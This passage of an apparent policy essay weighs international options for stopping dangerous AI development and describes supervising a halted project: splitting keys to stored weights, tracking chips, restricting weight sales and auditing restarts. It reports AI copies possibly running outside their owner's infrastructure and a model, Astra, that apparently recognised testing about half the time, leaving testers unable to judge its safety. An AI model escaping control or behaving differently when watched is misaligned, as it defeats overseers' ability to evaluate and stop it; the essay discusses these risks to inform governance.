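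Sabotage needs the least cooperation between governments but carries the greatest risk of war. Verified agreements need more cooperation, and a joint project needs the most and would create the most powerful single institution. The monitoring tools that verified agreements require would also make the other two options safer, because they would reduce false alarms and make outside attempts harder to hide. Verification is therefore the best investment for a government that doesn't know which arrangement it will end up with.

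### Looking after a halted project

Most proposals focus on stopping a project and give little detail on what happens next. A halted project still has its weights, chips and knowledgeable staff, so supervision needs to continue for as long as someone could use them to start again.

The weights are the hardest part. After South Africa revealed its nuclear weapons, international inspectors compared its production records with the uranium it still had. A similar check wouldn't work for weights, because copying a file leaves the original unchanged, so even a complete inventory can't prove that no other copy exists. The owner could delete the weights, but researchers would then lose the chance to find out what had gone wrong. A reasonable compromise would be to encrypt the weights and split the key between the company and an outside body, so that neither could restart the model alone.

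Some copies may already be running. Chan and colleagues cite the Hugging Face attack in warning that more capable systems might keep operating outside their owner's infrastructure. Halting such a project would require searching other people's computers, which one company has neither the means nor the right to do.

Chips need watching even after a company stops its research, because they don't stay idle for long. If the company rents its spare capacity to a competitor, the danger moves to the competitor. Model weights could also change hands if an attempt stalls and its owner runs out of money. They would be among the owner's most valuable assets, and without special rules an administrator might sell them to the highest bidder, including a foreign government or a less careful rival.

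The decision to restart a project matters as much as the decision to stop it. In October OpenAI resumed its frontier training and told the public 22 days later. A rule for halted projects could require the owner to give notice before restarting and let auditors check that it had fixed the fault. Passing tests would not be enough. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI's Astra could tell about half the time that researchers were testing it, and that the testers could not say whether it was safe. Auditors would therefore need to see what changed in the model's training, information of the kind companies are least willing to share.
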